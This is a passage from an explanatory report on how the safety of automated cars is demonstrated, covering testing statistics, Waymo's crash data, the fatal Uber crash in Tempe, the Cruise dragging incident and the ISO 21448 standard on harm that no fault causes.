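The size of the test set is a further limit. The independent engineers tested SMIRK's detector on 152,186 pedestrian images within 80 metres. If it had missed none, the rule of three would have shown only that its miss rate was below about one in 50,000 images, or 0.7 misses an hour at 10 frames a second. Even that bound is too optimistic, because many of the images were consecutive frames of the same simulated walk.

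Software engineers had already learned not to assume that failures are independent. One proposal for making software reliable was to have separate teams write the same program and use the majority result. Butler and Finelli calculate that if each of three programs runs once a second and fails independently once in a million runs, the voting system fails about once in 100 million hours. If the failures coincide, it could fail as often as once in 100 hours. They cite an experiment with 27 versions of one program and a million test inputs, in which the versions failed together far more often than independence would allow. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so a failure in one version suggests a difficult input on which the next version is also more likely to fail.

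The same assumption, that failures are independent, is tempting for sensors. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW validated a system that drives by itself in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. In the paper's simplified example, a car brakes if at least two of its three sensors (camera, lidar and radar) detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, one sensor never misses the pedestrian, another misses once and the third misses twice. If these failures are independent, the car misses about 1.1 pedestrians in 100,000. Testing the car as a black box would take about 100,000 successful stops to support the same estimate, a hundred times as much data.

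This saving is real, and it depends on designing the car in parts whose failures engineers can study separately. But all three sensors can miss the same pedestrian if a parked lorry hides them. Werling and colleagues start by assuming that the sensors fail independently, and their framework includes a separate analysis of sensors that fail together.

### Rare cases and unfamiliar roads

A benchmark score may no longer apply under distribution shift, when the data in use differs from the training and test data. Littlewood and Strigini made the same point about ordinary programs, whose reliability in one environment doesn't predict their reliability in another. SMIRK's score applies to simulated people in clear daylight, and nobody can use it to calculate a score for snow.

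Rare cases are a problem even when the source doesn't change. If a car handles 1,000 kinds of strange event badly, and meets each kind once in 100 million miles on average, together they cause a failure every 100,000 miles. After a million miles the developers have seen about ten of them, and if they fix all ten, the failure rate falls by 1%. A benchmark will contain few of these events unless somebody thought of them beforehand.

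Real software can behave like this. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. They also followed the testing of a command and control system from its 40th failure to its 130th. The running time grew nearly twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testers find the frequent faults first, so each later fix improves the program less.

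### Fleets, simulators and recorded drives

A bigger fleet is the most direct answer to Kalra and Paddock, who assumed 100 cars. Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving car project, had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Waymo reported 271.3 million miles through June 2026. At that pace, the fleet covers 275 million miles in less than a year and a half.

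But a fleet of that size exists only because the company has already launched the service. Kalra and Paddock asked what could be shown before launch, and they concluded that pilot studies might be an essential step before widespread use.

Simulation can test a driving system before launch, without putting it on public roads, and can concentrate on the situations that matter. *TeraSim* (2025) describes a simulator that generates realistic traffic, including rare dangerous behaviour, and uses it to estimate a crash rate. In about 6,000 test episodes, the open-source driving software Autoware Universe crashed 4.16 times per thousand miles, about 2,000 times as often as an average human driver.

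The experiment tested only the software that plans the car's path. The simulator gave this software the true positions of all surrounding objects and the state of the traffic lights, so mistakes in recognising pedestrians could not affect the result. Testing the camera network too would require artificial images that cause the same errors as real ones, and developers can only check that against real driving. A billion simulated miles reduce the statistical uncertainty about how the car performs in the simulator, but they do not remove any difference between the simulator and the road.

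*First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* (Highways News, November 2026) reports that ISO/PAS 34506:2026 gives developers and authorities a common method of judging whether a virtual test environment is trustworthy. The method has three levels: how well the simulation performs, how its makers developed it, and how the tester uses it. New United Nations rules, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, require manufacturers to combine virtual, track and road tests and to show that the test environments are credible. The ISO document can support that evidence but does not replace the requirements. Wayve, a British developer of automated driving that contributed to the document, wants it extended to cover the latest simulation methods.

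Developers also replay recorded drives, feeding the camera and radar data to a new network and comparing its detections with the old ones. Replay uses real images, so it is a good test of recognition, and it quickly shows whether the new version misses somebody the old one detected. It is less useful for testing decisions. If the new version would have braked earlier, the recorded cyclist still rides as if the car hadn't, so the rest of the recording no longer shows what would have happened.

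### Do the old miles count after an update?

Practitioners then retrain the network on the failures they find. This usually works, but it means the miles on record were driven with a version the company no longer uses.

Littlewood and Strigini discuss the same difficulty with repaired programs. A bad repair can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse it can make the program. They thought the only way to be confident that it hasn't was to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure. With hand-written code, a reviewer can at least read the changed lines, but retraining can change every number in a network.

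Reliability growth models use the old record, extrapolating from the times between failures to predict how reliable the program is after its latest repair. Butler and Finelli fitted one to a program whose failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08% as its programmers removed the first six bugs. Reaching their aviation target would have required removing 23 bugs, and finding the last one would have taken about 340,000 years. A growth model can help a team plan its testing at modest reliability levels, but it can't get the team to extreme ones.

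Read strictly, the statistics reset the count to zero with every update. Carrying over every old mile would be too generous, since it assumes that no update ever makes the car worse. A compromise is to judge the company's way of producing releases instead of any single release. If $n$ releases in a row have been good, and one starts with no opinion, the probability that the next is good is

$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}.$$

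After 20 good releases, the formula gives a 21/22 chance, or about 95%, that the next one will be good. Littlewood and Strigini, who apply the formula to development methods in general, think its assumptions are probably optimistic. A 1-in-22 chance of a bad release is too high if a bad release can kill people, so a company would still need simulation, replay and track tests to catch a bad release before launch.

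Waymo similarly approves each release through a separate safety framework and uses the crash statistics afterwards to check whether that process works. It says the statistics are not meant to establish what level of safety is reasonable.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with police-reported crashes of human-driven cars in the areas where it operates: Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The human figures exclude freeways and give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. They also include an upward correction for injury crashes that people never report to the police. These are the results for the 271.3 million miles to June 2026:

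| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The counts are derived from Waymo's published percentages and differences, and the intervals are calculated here from those counts. The calculation treats the human rate as exact, which makes little difference because that rate is based on billions of miles. The intervals account only for chance, not for possible errors such as a wrong correction for unreported injuries.

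The estimated reduction in injury crashes has been stable. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two earlier studies of Waymo's driving. The first found 80% fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles. The second, from 2025, covered 56.7 million miles and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Since the first study, the mileage has grown 38-fold and the estimate has changed by two percentage points. This is some evidence that Waymo's updates haven't made the cars worse on average, although a short-lived bad release could go unnoticed in the total.

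Waymo produced most of these figures itself, from crash reports that American regulators require. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, did its own count from the reports. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They found 64, which is 68% fewer per mile than human drivers had in the same places. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent, close to Waymo's own figure. Because there were only 64 crashes, the uncertainty from chance alone puts the overall reduction between about 59% and 75%. The researchers' judgement of what people would report adds more uncertainty.

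The results for individual cities vary more. IIHS found a reduction of only 35% in San Francisco and a 4% increase in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures cover different periods and kinds of crash, so they don't contradict each other, but the measured reduction depends heavily on what one counts.

Waymo has newer cars than the average driver, but this explains very little of its advantage. The reinsurance company Swiss Re tested this with Waymo, using liability claims from 25.3 million miles. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars with modern assistance systems.

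Together, the studies leave little doubt that Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes per mile than average human drivers on the same streets. That average includes drunk and tired drivers, and Waymo says it can't calculate a comparable crash rate for sober, attentive ones because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Its comparison also doesn't adjust for the time of day, and its cities get hardly any snow. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) add that the cars use only urban roads mapped in advance. Other robotaxi companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for them.

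Crash totals also give a safety engineer few clues about what to repair, so somebody has to read the individual reports. The newsletter Understanding AI reviewed 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes and judged that the crash most clearly Waymo's fault was arguably one in which a wheel came off. That was a mechanical failure, which the older safety methods already cover.

### Deaths are still too rare to compare

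At the 2013 American rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. The rule of three begins to give an answer at about that distance, and only for a fleet with no deaths. Kalra and Paddock's formula for fleets that have had deaths raises the distance needed from 275 million miles to about 435 million after one death, 578 million after two, and 711 million after three.

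Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries, so at most three of the crashes in its total were fatal. Depending on how many were fatal, Waymo may need from a few million to more than 400 million more miles to show a death rate below the national one. If nobody else died, even the longest distance would take little more than two years at its 2026 pace.

The national rate is only a rough comparison. It includes freeways, country roads and motorcyclists, and Waymo advises against using national averages because crash rates vary so much from place to place. The large drop in serious injuries makes a drop in deaths likely but doesn't prove it, because a car could avoid many ordinary collisions and still have a rare failure that is usually fatal.

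### Proofs about networks

A mathematical proof would avoid the need for so many miles, because it covers every input in a range instead of a sample. For a network $f$ and an image $x$, a verification tool typically tries to prove that

$$f(x') = f(x) \quad\text{whenever}\quad |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every pixel } i.$$

In words, changing each pixel by up to $\varepsilon$ never changes the answer. One such proof covers more images than anyone could test.

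In 2017 a tool called Reluplex proved properties of networks for an experimental aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each network had 300 neurons and only five inputs, including the distance and speed of the other aircraft, so engineers could write requirements in physical terms, such as what the network should advise when the other aircraft is far away and slow. By the mid-2020s, tools could verify some image classifiers with millions of parameters, but usually only for very small changes to particular images.

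Littlewood and Strigini expected better techniques to make errors in proofs much less common, but they thought a proof would still apply only to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may not match the real world. The time-to-collision code in SMIRK has a complete description, so a proof about it would be very valuable. A tool can also prove that slight noise won't change the pedestrian detector's answer for one photograph of a child, but it can't prove that the detector will recognize the next child, because nobody has defined "child" in terms of pixels.

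## What did the fatal Uber crash of 2018 reveal?

Companies began testing automated cars on public roads before anyone had settled how to show that the cars were safe. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, outside a crosswalk. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own driving system. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the system made a mistake.

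The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents without assigning blame, obtained the car's records. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), contains a timeline in tenths of a second.

### From first detection to emergency

Uber's software classified each object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It used the class to assign the object a likely goal. For example, it assumed that a vehicle in a traffic lane would keep driving along it. The software then predicted the object's path from this goal and the object's earlier positions. It assigned no goal to objects classed as "other" and treated them as standing still.

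Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. Each change turned Herzberg into a new object with no history of movement.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between standing still and along the left lane |
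| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

Herzberg was walking across the road from left to right, but the software never predicted that she would cross. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to pass her on the right, the side she was walking towards, but by 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible.

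With full braking, the car could stop from 44 mph in 2.1 seconds. The sensors had detected the pedestrian about 3.5 seconds before the car had to start braking to stop short of her.

### One second without braking

Uber defined an emergency as one that required the car to decelerate at more than 7 m/s², or to increase its braking at more than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software held back the brakes for one second while it rechecked the hazard or the operator took over. The operator got no warning when that second began. Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently when it didn't need to. This is the ghost-braking hazard from the SMIRK project, and Uber reduced it by relying on the operator to deal with real emergencies.

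After that second, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow the car gently, as it did 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after impact.

Roughly estimated from the recorded speeds, and ignoring any lag in the brakes, braking without the delay and within Uber's limits would have slowed the car to between 30 and 35 mph by the same point. Under the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later, the car would have slowed to a little over 20 mph.

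### The missing backups

The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Uber switched it off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of how Herzberg crossed the road. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo's simulation assumed ideal sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle. The standard car also either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly in that test.

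The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, and looked up about one second before impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking or steering in time to prevent the crash.

Until the autumn of 2017, a second employee sat beside the driver and recorded unusual events. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. Other developers, including General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, used two people, according to Fortune (2019). Uber's cars had cameras facing the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video.

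The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a machine that rarely fails. She had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber was relying on the operator's ability to intervene in time, which ISO 26262 calls controllability, but its own test programme was reducing that ability.

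### Which mistakes came from machine learning?

The NTSB doesn't identify which components Uber had trained and which it had programmed by hand. The classification of objects probably relied on machine learning. The other failures look like decisions that people made:

| What went wrong | Kind of failure | What Uber changed by December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| The software never recognised a pedestrian | Probably an error by a trained component | Newer software, which recognised her in a simulation |
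| Each new class erased the earlier positions | Design rule | The software keeps the positions |
| Pedestrians had no goal of crossing away from a crosswalk | Missing requirement | Crossing there is a possible goal |
| The car delayed braking and wouldn't brake hard just to soften a crash | Inadequate hazard analysis | No delay, and hard braking even when a crash is unavoidable |
| Uber's system replaced Volvo's without matching its abilities | Inadequate hazard analysis | Volvo's system stays on |
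| One operator worked with little supervision | Missing safety organisation | Two operators, and a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away |

Even the first row is uncertain, because the NTSB gives two different explanations. In one passage, it says the software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian because she was away from a crosswalk and the design didn't allow for jaywalking. In another, it says the software could identify pedestrians but wouldn't assign them the goal of jaywalking. If the first explanation is right, the wrong classification also resulted from a missing requirement.

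A better classifier might have prevented the crash by itself. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the same investigation, the software could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk if it consistently classified them as one. Better rules might also have been enough, even with the same unreliable classifier. Software that stored the victim's earlier positions could have detected that something was moving steadily into the car's lane.

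Safety engineers could cite the crash as support for hazard analysis. Uber's training course used motorised dummies to prepare operators for jaywalking pedestrians, and operators encountered real jaywalkers on the road. The company therefore knew about the hazard, but it had not required the software to handle it. Tracing the hazard through to the code would have exposed this gap.

Machine learning practitioners could reply that much of the damage came from rules that worked as intended. The driving system reported no sensor or system failure, and the braking delay worked as designed. Verification would not have caught the problem because the specification was wrong. A team that skips hazard analysis and validation can still write code that passes every test.

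Practitioners could also point to how quickly Uber improved the software. Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a version from September 2018, which recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original impact and started braking more than four seconds before it. Uber had planned some of the changes before the crash. However, Uber ran the simulation itself, on a case everyone already knew about, so the result is weak evidence of how the software would handle other unusual pedestrians.

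Uber's test record had given little warning of the crash. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, mentions that Uber's test cars had been in 37 incidents in the preceding year and a half. Another vehicle had hit the Uber car in 33 of them, and the Uber car had hit something in only two, a bent bollard and a parked car. The fleet had also driven the 11.2-mile route about 50,000 times, a total of about 560,000 miles. By the rule of three, even that distance without a death shows only that the death rate is below about one per 190,000 miles, a limit hundreds of times higher than the American average.

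### A company without a safety department

Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division, no formal safety plan and no full-time safety manager. The head of operations also served as safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management. The NTSB attributed the unit's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to address their complacency to an inadequate safety culture, meaning the shared values and habits that shape how an organisation manages safety.

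This finding goes beyond both professions' usual evidence. Neither a benchmark score nor a traceability table shows whether anyone may stop the testing, although the standards do ask for independent assessors. After the crash, Uber created a safety department separate from development and testing, and put people with long experience in safety management in charge. Any employee could now report a concern and ask for testing to stop. Tests resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. Uber reported that removing the braking delay had caused no increase in false alarms, but the cars were then driving at little more than half their earlier top speed.

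The NTSB recommended that Uber finish building a safety management system, a company-wide set of policies and procedures for finding and controlling risks. It wanted Arizona to make developers apply for permission to test, with experts reviewing their plans. It also asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, to require safety self-assessments from developers and evaluate each one. Submission was voluntary at the time, and only 16 developers had submitted an assessment, while 62 held permits to test in California.

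None of the recommendations set a minimum level of performance for the software. The NTSB accepted that a standard measure of perception would be hard to develop, and concentrated on safeguards around an imperfect system. It had also told the government that on-road testing by manufacturers "cannot serve to demonstrate safety", and that developers should define system safety before they start. Safety engineers work in the same order. Kalra and Paddock had thought pilot studies might be an essential step, but the two positions are compatible if a pilot study has backups that don't depend on the software being right.

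### Cruise, five years later

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi also hit her, stopped for less than a tenth of a second, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. She survived with critical injuries. Cruise (2024) published two investigations it had commissioned, one by the engineering consultancy Exponent and the other by the law firm Quinn Emanuel.

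Exponent concluded that the taxi might not have been able to avoid hitting her, and that a human driver probably couldn't have either. But an attentive human would have stopped to investigate. The taxi drove on because its software misclassified a frontal impact as a side impact. Just before the collision, the sensors used for this classification could detect only her raised leg. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but the software responded to a side impact by pulling over into the outermost lane. The taxi was already in that lane, but an error in its map prevented the software from recognizing this.

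Cruise's software also had trouble classifying the pedestrian, but this didn't affect what it did after the collision, because its collision response treated anything that wasn't a vehicle as a person, including objects it couldn't classify. Uber's software had treated unknown objects as stationary. Cruise's rule was much safer, but the design still let the car move off after hitting a person without first finding out where the person was.

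On paper, Cruise also had the kind of organisation that the NTSB had wanted at Uber, including a safety management system. Neither investigation examined how well this organisation worked, so we can't tell from them whether Cruise's engineers had learned from Tempe. Both investigations do show that Cruise's managers handled the aftermath badly. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the next day. Cruise's representatives tried to play a video of it but had trouble with the internet connection, and they didn't mention the dragging aloud. The company's first two written reports to NHTSA also left it out. A paralegal was mainly responsible for preparing those reports, with little oversight from Cruise's lawyers.

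Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, and found no proof of intent to deceive. Its investigators worked for Cruise and General Motors and did not interview the regulators. In a commentary on the report, Luu sees a clash between the cultures of technology companies and safety-critical industries, and thinks the conduct the report condemns is normal at technology companies. This may explain the conduct, but it is a poor defence, because the self-assessments the NTSB wanted are useful only if companies report openly.

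Two crashes can't show how common these failures were. Investigators studied Uber and Cruise because of their crashes, and there is no comparable account of companies that had the same weaknesses but avoided a crash by luck, or of companies that managed their risks well.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. In its order, the department accused the company of failing to disclose the car's second movement, which officials had learned about from another agency. Cruise lost much of its senior leadership and cut about a quarter of its staff. Smart Cities Dive reported that by January 2024 the Justice Department, the Securities and Exchange Commission, NHTSA and California's utilities regulator had all opened investigations.

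## How did ISO 21448 deal with harm that no fault causes?

Uber's driving system reported no failure on the night of the Tempe crash, and its braking delay worked as designed. Similarly, a neural network can miss a pedestrian filmed against a low sun even when the camera works, the code runs correctly, and the network computes what it was trained to compute. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, so it does little to address such cases.

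In January 2019, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, a 54-page provisional text on harm that no fault causes. The full standard, ISO 21448, followed in June 2022. It is more than three times as long and covers every level of driving automation. Engineers usually call its subject SOTIF, short for "safety of the intended functionality".

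According to the introduction of ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), the ISO 26262 series assumes that the intended function is safe and addresses faults that make the car deviate from it. ISO 21448 drops that assumption. It accepts that a misread scene could be called a systematic fault, but prescribes different measures for it. An engineer corrects an ordinary software fault, but may have to restrict where or when the function operates if a camera can't cope with glare.

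ISO 21448 isn't meant for older functions that already have trusted test methods, and it gives airbags as an example. The airbag that went off over a pothole was a clear case of harm without a fault, but the standard leaves such cases to those methods.

### Insufficiencies and triggering conditions

A functional insufficiency is a limit of specification or performance that can cause harm even when nothing has broken. An incomplete rule for following distance that lets a car drive too close to the one ahead is an insufficiency of specification, and a sensor range that is too short is an insufficiency of performance.

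Either kind of insufficiency can stay harmless for years until a triggering condition activates it. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system on a highway misidentifies a road sign as a car and brakes. The insufficiency is the system's poor accuracy, and the triggering condition is whatever caused it to misidentify that particular sign.

Suppose a real car with SMIRK's design drives towards a low sun. The triggering condition is glare that washes out the image. The camera handles strong contrast badly and the network was trained on few such images, so it detects nobody and the car doesn't brake. Harm follows only if someone is in the road and the driver doesn't brake either. There may also be an insufficiency of specification, since "clear daylight" in SMIRK's operational design domain doesn't exclude a low sun.

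Hand-written software can have the same weaknesses. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) applies the method to a planner that chooses the car's path by solving an optimisation problem. Uber's rule for erasing a pedestrian's earlier positions would also fit the definition, with the changing classifications as the trigger. (Uber's test cars themselves would have been outside the standard, which applies to series production vehicles.)

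ISO 21448 also covers foreseeable misuse. A driver who switches on a motorway function in a city can trigger an error directly. If a driver falls asleep, that doesn't cause the error, but the driver can't correct it. According to the standard, the second case typically involves two insufficiencies, one in the driving function and one in whatever should have detected that the driver was asleep. This answers the complaint by Salay and colleagues that ISO 26262 did not account for a driver who trusts a working system too much.

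*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) shows that the standard's definitions of hazard, triggering condition and functional insufficiency are circular, because all three rely on "hazardous behaviour", which the standard does not define independently. A team must therefore decide for itself how late braking can be before it is hazardous, and every later count of hazardous scenarios depends on that decision.

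### Four kinds of scenario

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they make this particular system behave hazardously, and by whether the team knows about them. For the braking system, the four areas might contain these cases:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: an adult crossing in good light | Area 2: a pedestrian against a low sun, whom the network missed in tests |
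| Unknown | Area 4: a person on stilts, whom nobody has tested but the network would detect | Area 3: a person carrying a mattress, whom nobody has tested and the network would miss |

The team tries to shrink both hazardous areas. But *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) points out that an area's size represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. Low sun on a busy commuter road may injure more people than a thousand scenarios involving people in unusual costumes, so the team also has to estimate how often each scenario occurs and how bad the result would be. It can do this case by case for known scenarios but has to rely on statistical testing for unknown ones.

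### Working through the low sun

The work starts with a specification and a list of hazards, much as under ISO 26262. However, the engineers set an acceptance criterion for the risk that will remain. They don't assign an ASIL, according to *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* (2023).

Next they look for insufficiencies and for conditions that could trigger them. The 2023 use case starts from the operational design domain and adds one triggering condition at a time, which makes it easy to see what caused a failure. A first pass like this would find the low sun, but it could miss a failure that needs both low sun and a wet, reflective road.

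If the car responds unacceptably, the team changes the function. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) lists several kinds of change. The team could modify the system with a better camera or more low-sun training images. It could restrict the function to lower speeds when the sun is close to the camera's line of sight, or hand over to the driver with a warning that emergency braking is unavailable. Braking on the radar signal alone would bring back ghost braking. After any change, the team updates the specification and repeats the analysis, because the change can introduce new hazards.

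Engineers then test the known scenarios. They check the sensors, the planning software and the brakes separately, then the whole car. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes pass-fail criteria based on the vehicle's response. Here the criterion could be stopping for a dummy at a series of sun angles.

No one has listed the person carrying a mattress as a scenario, so the team can only hope to find such people through long drives, simulation and recorded data. When a test car meets one and fails to react, the scenario moves from Area 3 to Area 2. The developers then collect similar images, retrain the network and test it again. If it now detects the person, the scenario moves to Area 1.

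The hazardous areas can also grow, because a retrained network may miss someone the old one detected.

### Why this was a large concession

Under ISO 21448, a company can release a network that it knows will miss some pedestrians, provided the remaining risk is low enough, whereas ISO 26262 calls for a correction when a software test fails. Safety engineers, who had long accepted a residual failure rate for hardware, now accepted one for the behaviour of software that was running correctly.

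Under ISO 21448, long-term driving and simulation also count as evidence, because nobody can derive every dangerous scenario from a requirement. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) notes that the standard acknowledges possible gaps in the requirements themselves. This is a large concession for safety engineers. The final judgement compares the remaining risk with a stated criterion, whereas ISO 26262 sets the required rigour of the work. Spanfelner and colleagues had proposed much of this in 2012.

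Machine learning practitioners can't use a detector's average precision of 0.9945 as evidence under ISO 21448 until somebody works out which pedestrians the detector misses and what the car then does. ISO 26262 still applies to faults, so a team has to satisfy both standards.

ISO 21448 was written with trained networks in mind. The introduction to the 2021 draft, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), says that the problems of perception and robustness "also" apply to machine learning, while the final text says they are relevant to it "in particular". But the draft's guidance on machine learning fills only about six pages of an annex, and *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) found that car standards still paid less attention to data than general AI standards did. ISO/PAS 8800 later extended the approach to AI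 components.

### When can a team stop looking?

An acceptance criterion can be a number taken from traffic statistics, such as one accident in so many kilometres, or a comparison. For example, ISO suggests that an unwanted tug from a lane-keeping system might be acceptable if it is no worse than a gust of wind, which drivers can handle. The team then chooses a validation target, a test result that would show the car meets the criterion.

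Ghost braking shows how one leads to the other. The numbers here are invented. Suppose the company will accept one rear-end crash from ghost braking per 100 million kilometres, and that one in 100 ghost brakings causes such a crash. The permitted rate of ghost braking is then

$$r_{\text{braking}} = \frac{r_{\text{crash}}}{P(\text{crash}\mid\text{braking})} = \frac{1/10^{8}\ \text{km}}{1/100} = \frac{1}{10^{6}\ \text{km}}.$$

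By the rule of three, 3 million kilometres without any ghost braking would support, with 95% confidence, a rate of at most one per million kilometres. If it happens once, the team needs about 4.7 million kilometres. That is feasible for a large carmaker, and far easier than waiting for crashes. But the target depends on a guess that one ghost braking in 100 causes a crash, and the true share varies with how closely people follow the car ahead.

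Such a target tells the team when to end a particular test. It doesn't tell them that Area 3 is nearly empty, since nobody can count scenarios that nobody has found. There is a partial way round this, which Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good devised for other purposes. If testers have driven $m$ miles and met $n_1$ kinds of hazardous scenario exactly once, they should expect new kinds to appear at a rate of about

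$$\frac{n_1}{m}.$$

In the earlier example, a car had 1,000 rare weaknesses, and after a million miles its developers had seen about ten of them, nearly all only once. The formula correctly predicts a new weakness every 100,000 miles.

This estimate can give a team good reason to keep testing, but it is a poor guide to when to stop. Once every known kind has turned up at least twice, the estimate drops to zero, which is too optimistic, and the team again has to argue from the number of miles driven without a surprise. The estimate also leaves out scenarios that nobody recognised as hazardous, does not predict whether the next one will kill someone, and applies only while the software and the roads stay the same.

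According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), ISO 21448 suggests 16 methods of evaluating the residual risk but gives no thresholds for the number or probability of hazardous scenarios. At the end, the team reviews the results for known and unknown scenarios and makes a recommendation about release. The risk must not be unreasonable, which ISO defines by "valid societal moral concepts", so two competent teams could disagree about the same car.

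Because the search has no natural end, the 2022 edition added a chapter on what to do after launch. The manufacturer watches for incidents in the field, evaluates them and resolves the problems.

### The carmakers' own framework

While ISO was working on SOTIF, eleven companies, including BMW, Volkswagen, Daimler, Baidu and Intel (which then owned Mobileye), wrote a broader guide to building automated cars. Audi's *Automotive and Mobility Industry Leaders Publish First-of-its-Kind Framework* announced the guide, "Safety First for Automated Driving", in July 2019. The white paper cites the provisional SOTIF text and ISO 26262, and sets out twelve principles for cars that drive themselves at least part of the time.

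The companies aimed for a positive risk balance, meaning that automated cars should cause less harm than the average human driver. This goal makes an acceptance criterion more concrete, but it doesn't specify which drivers and roads to compare. Werling and colleagues describe BMW using the same goal for its first Level 3 system, which drives by itself in limited conditions but needs a person ready to take over. BMW assessed the risks from faults, performance limits and incomplete specifications together.

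The white paper was non-binding, and the companies said in it that they wanted to contribute to a standard, not set one. ISO turned the material into a technical report, ISO/TR 4804, in 2020. In April 2025, ISO replaced the report with ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems*, which concentrates on Level 3 and Level 4 automation. A Level 4 car needs nobody ready to take over while it is within its operational design domain.

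ISO/TS 5083 is a technical specification, a step short of a full international standard. ISO exempts systems that were already in operation or under development when it was published, so it will take years to affect many cars. ISO has listed it for revision since December 2025. ISO 21448 is also under review, according to BSI's catalogue entry for the British edition, *Road vehicles. Safety of the intended functionality* (2022).

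### What TÜV SÜD certified at Mobileye

On 22 October 2026, Mobileye received the first inspection certificate that TÜV SÜD has issued for the development of automatic emergency braking. Gasgoo's *Mobileye Receives TÜV SÜD's First AEB Development and Testing Certificate* (2026) reports that the auditors examined Mobileye's development process and how the company identifies, assesses and reduces risks. They confirmed that the process complies with ISO 21448. The audit covered hazards that arise when the system works as designed, including those caused by the limits of its sensors and perception.

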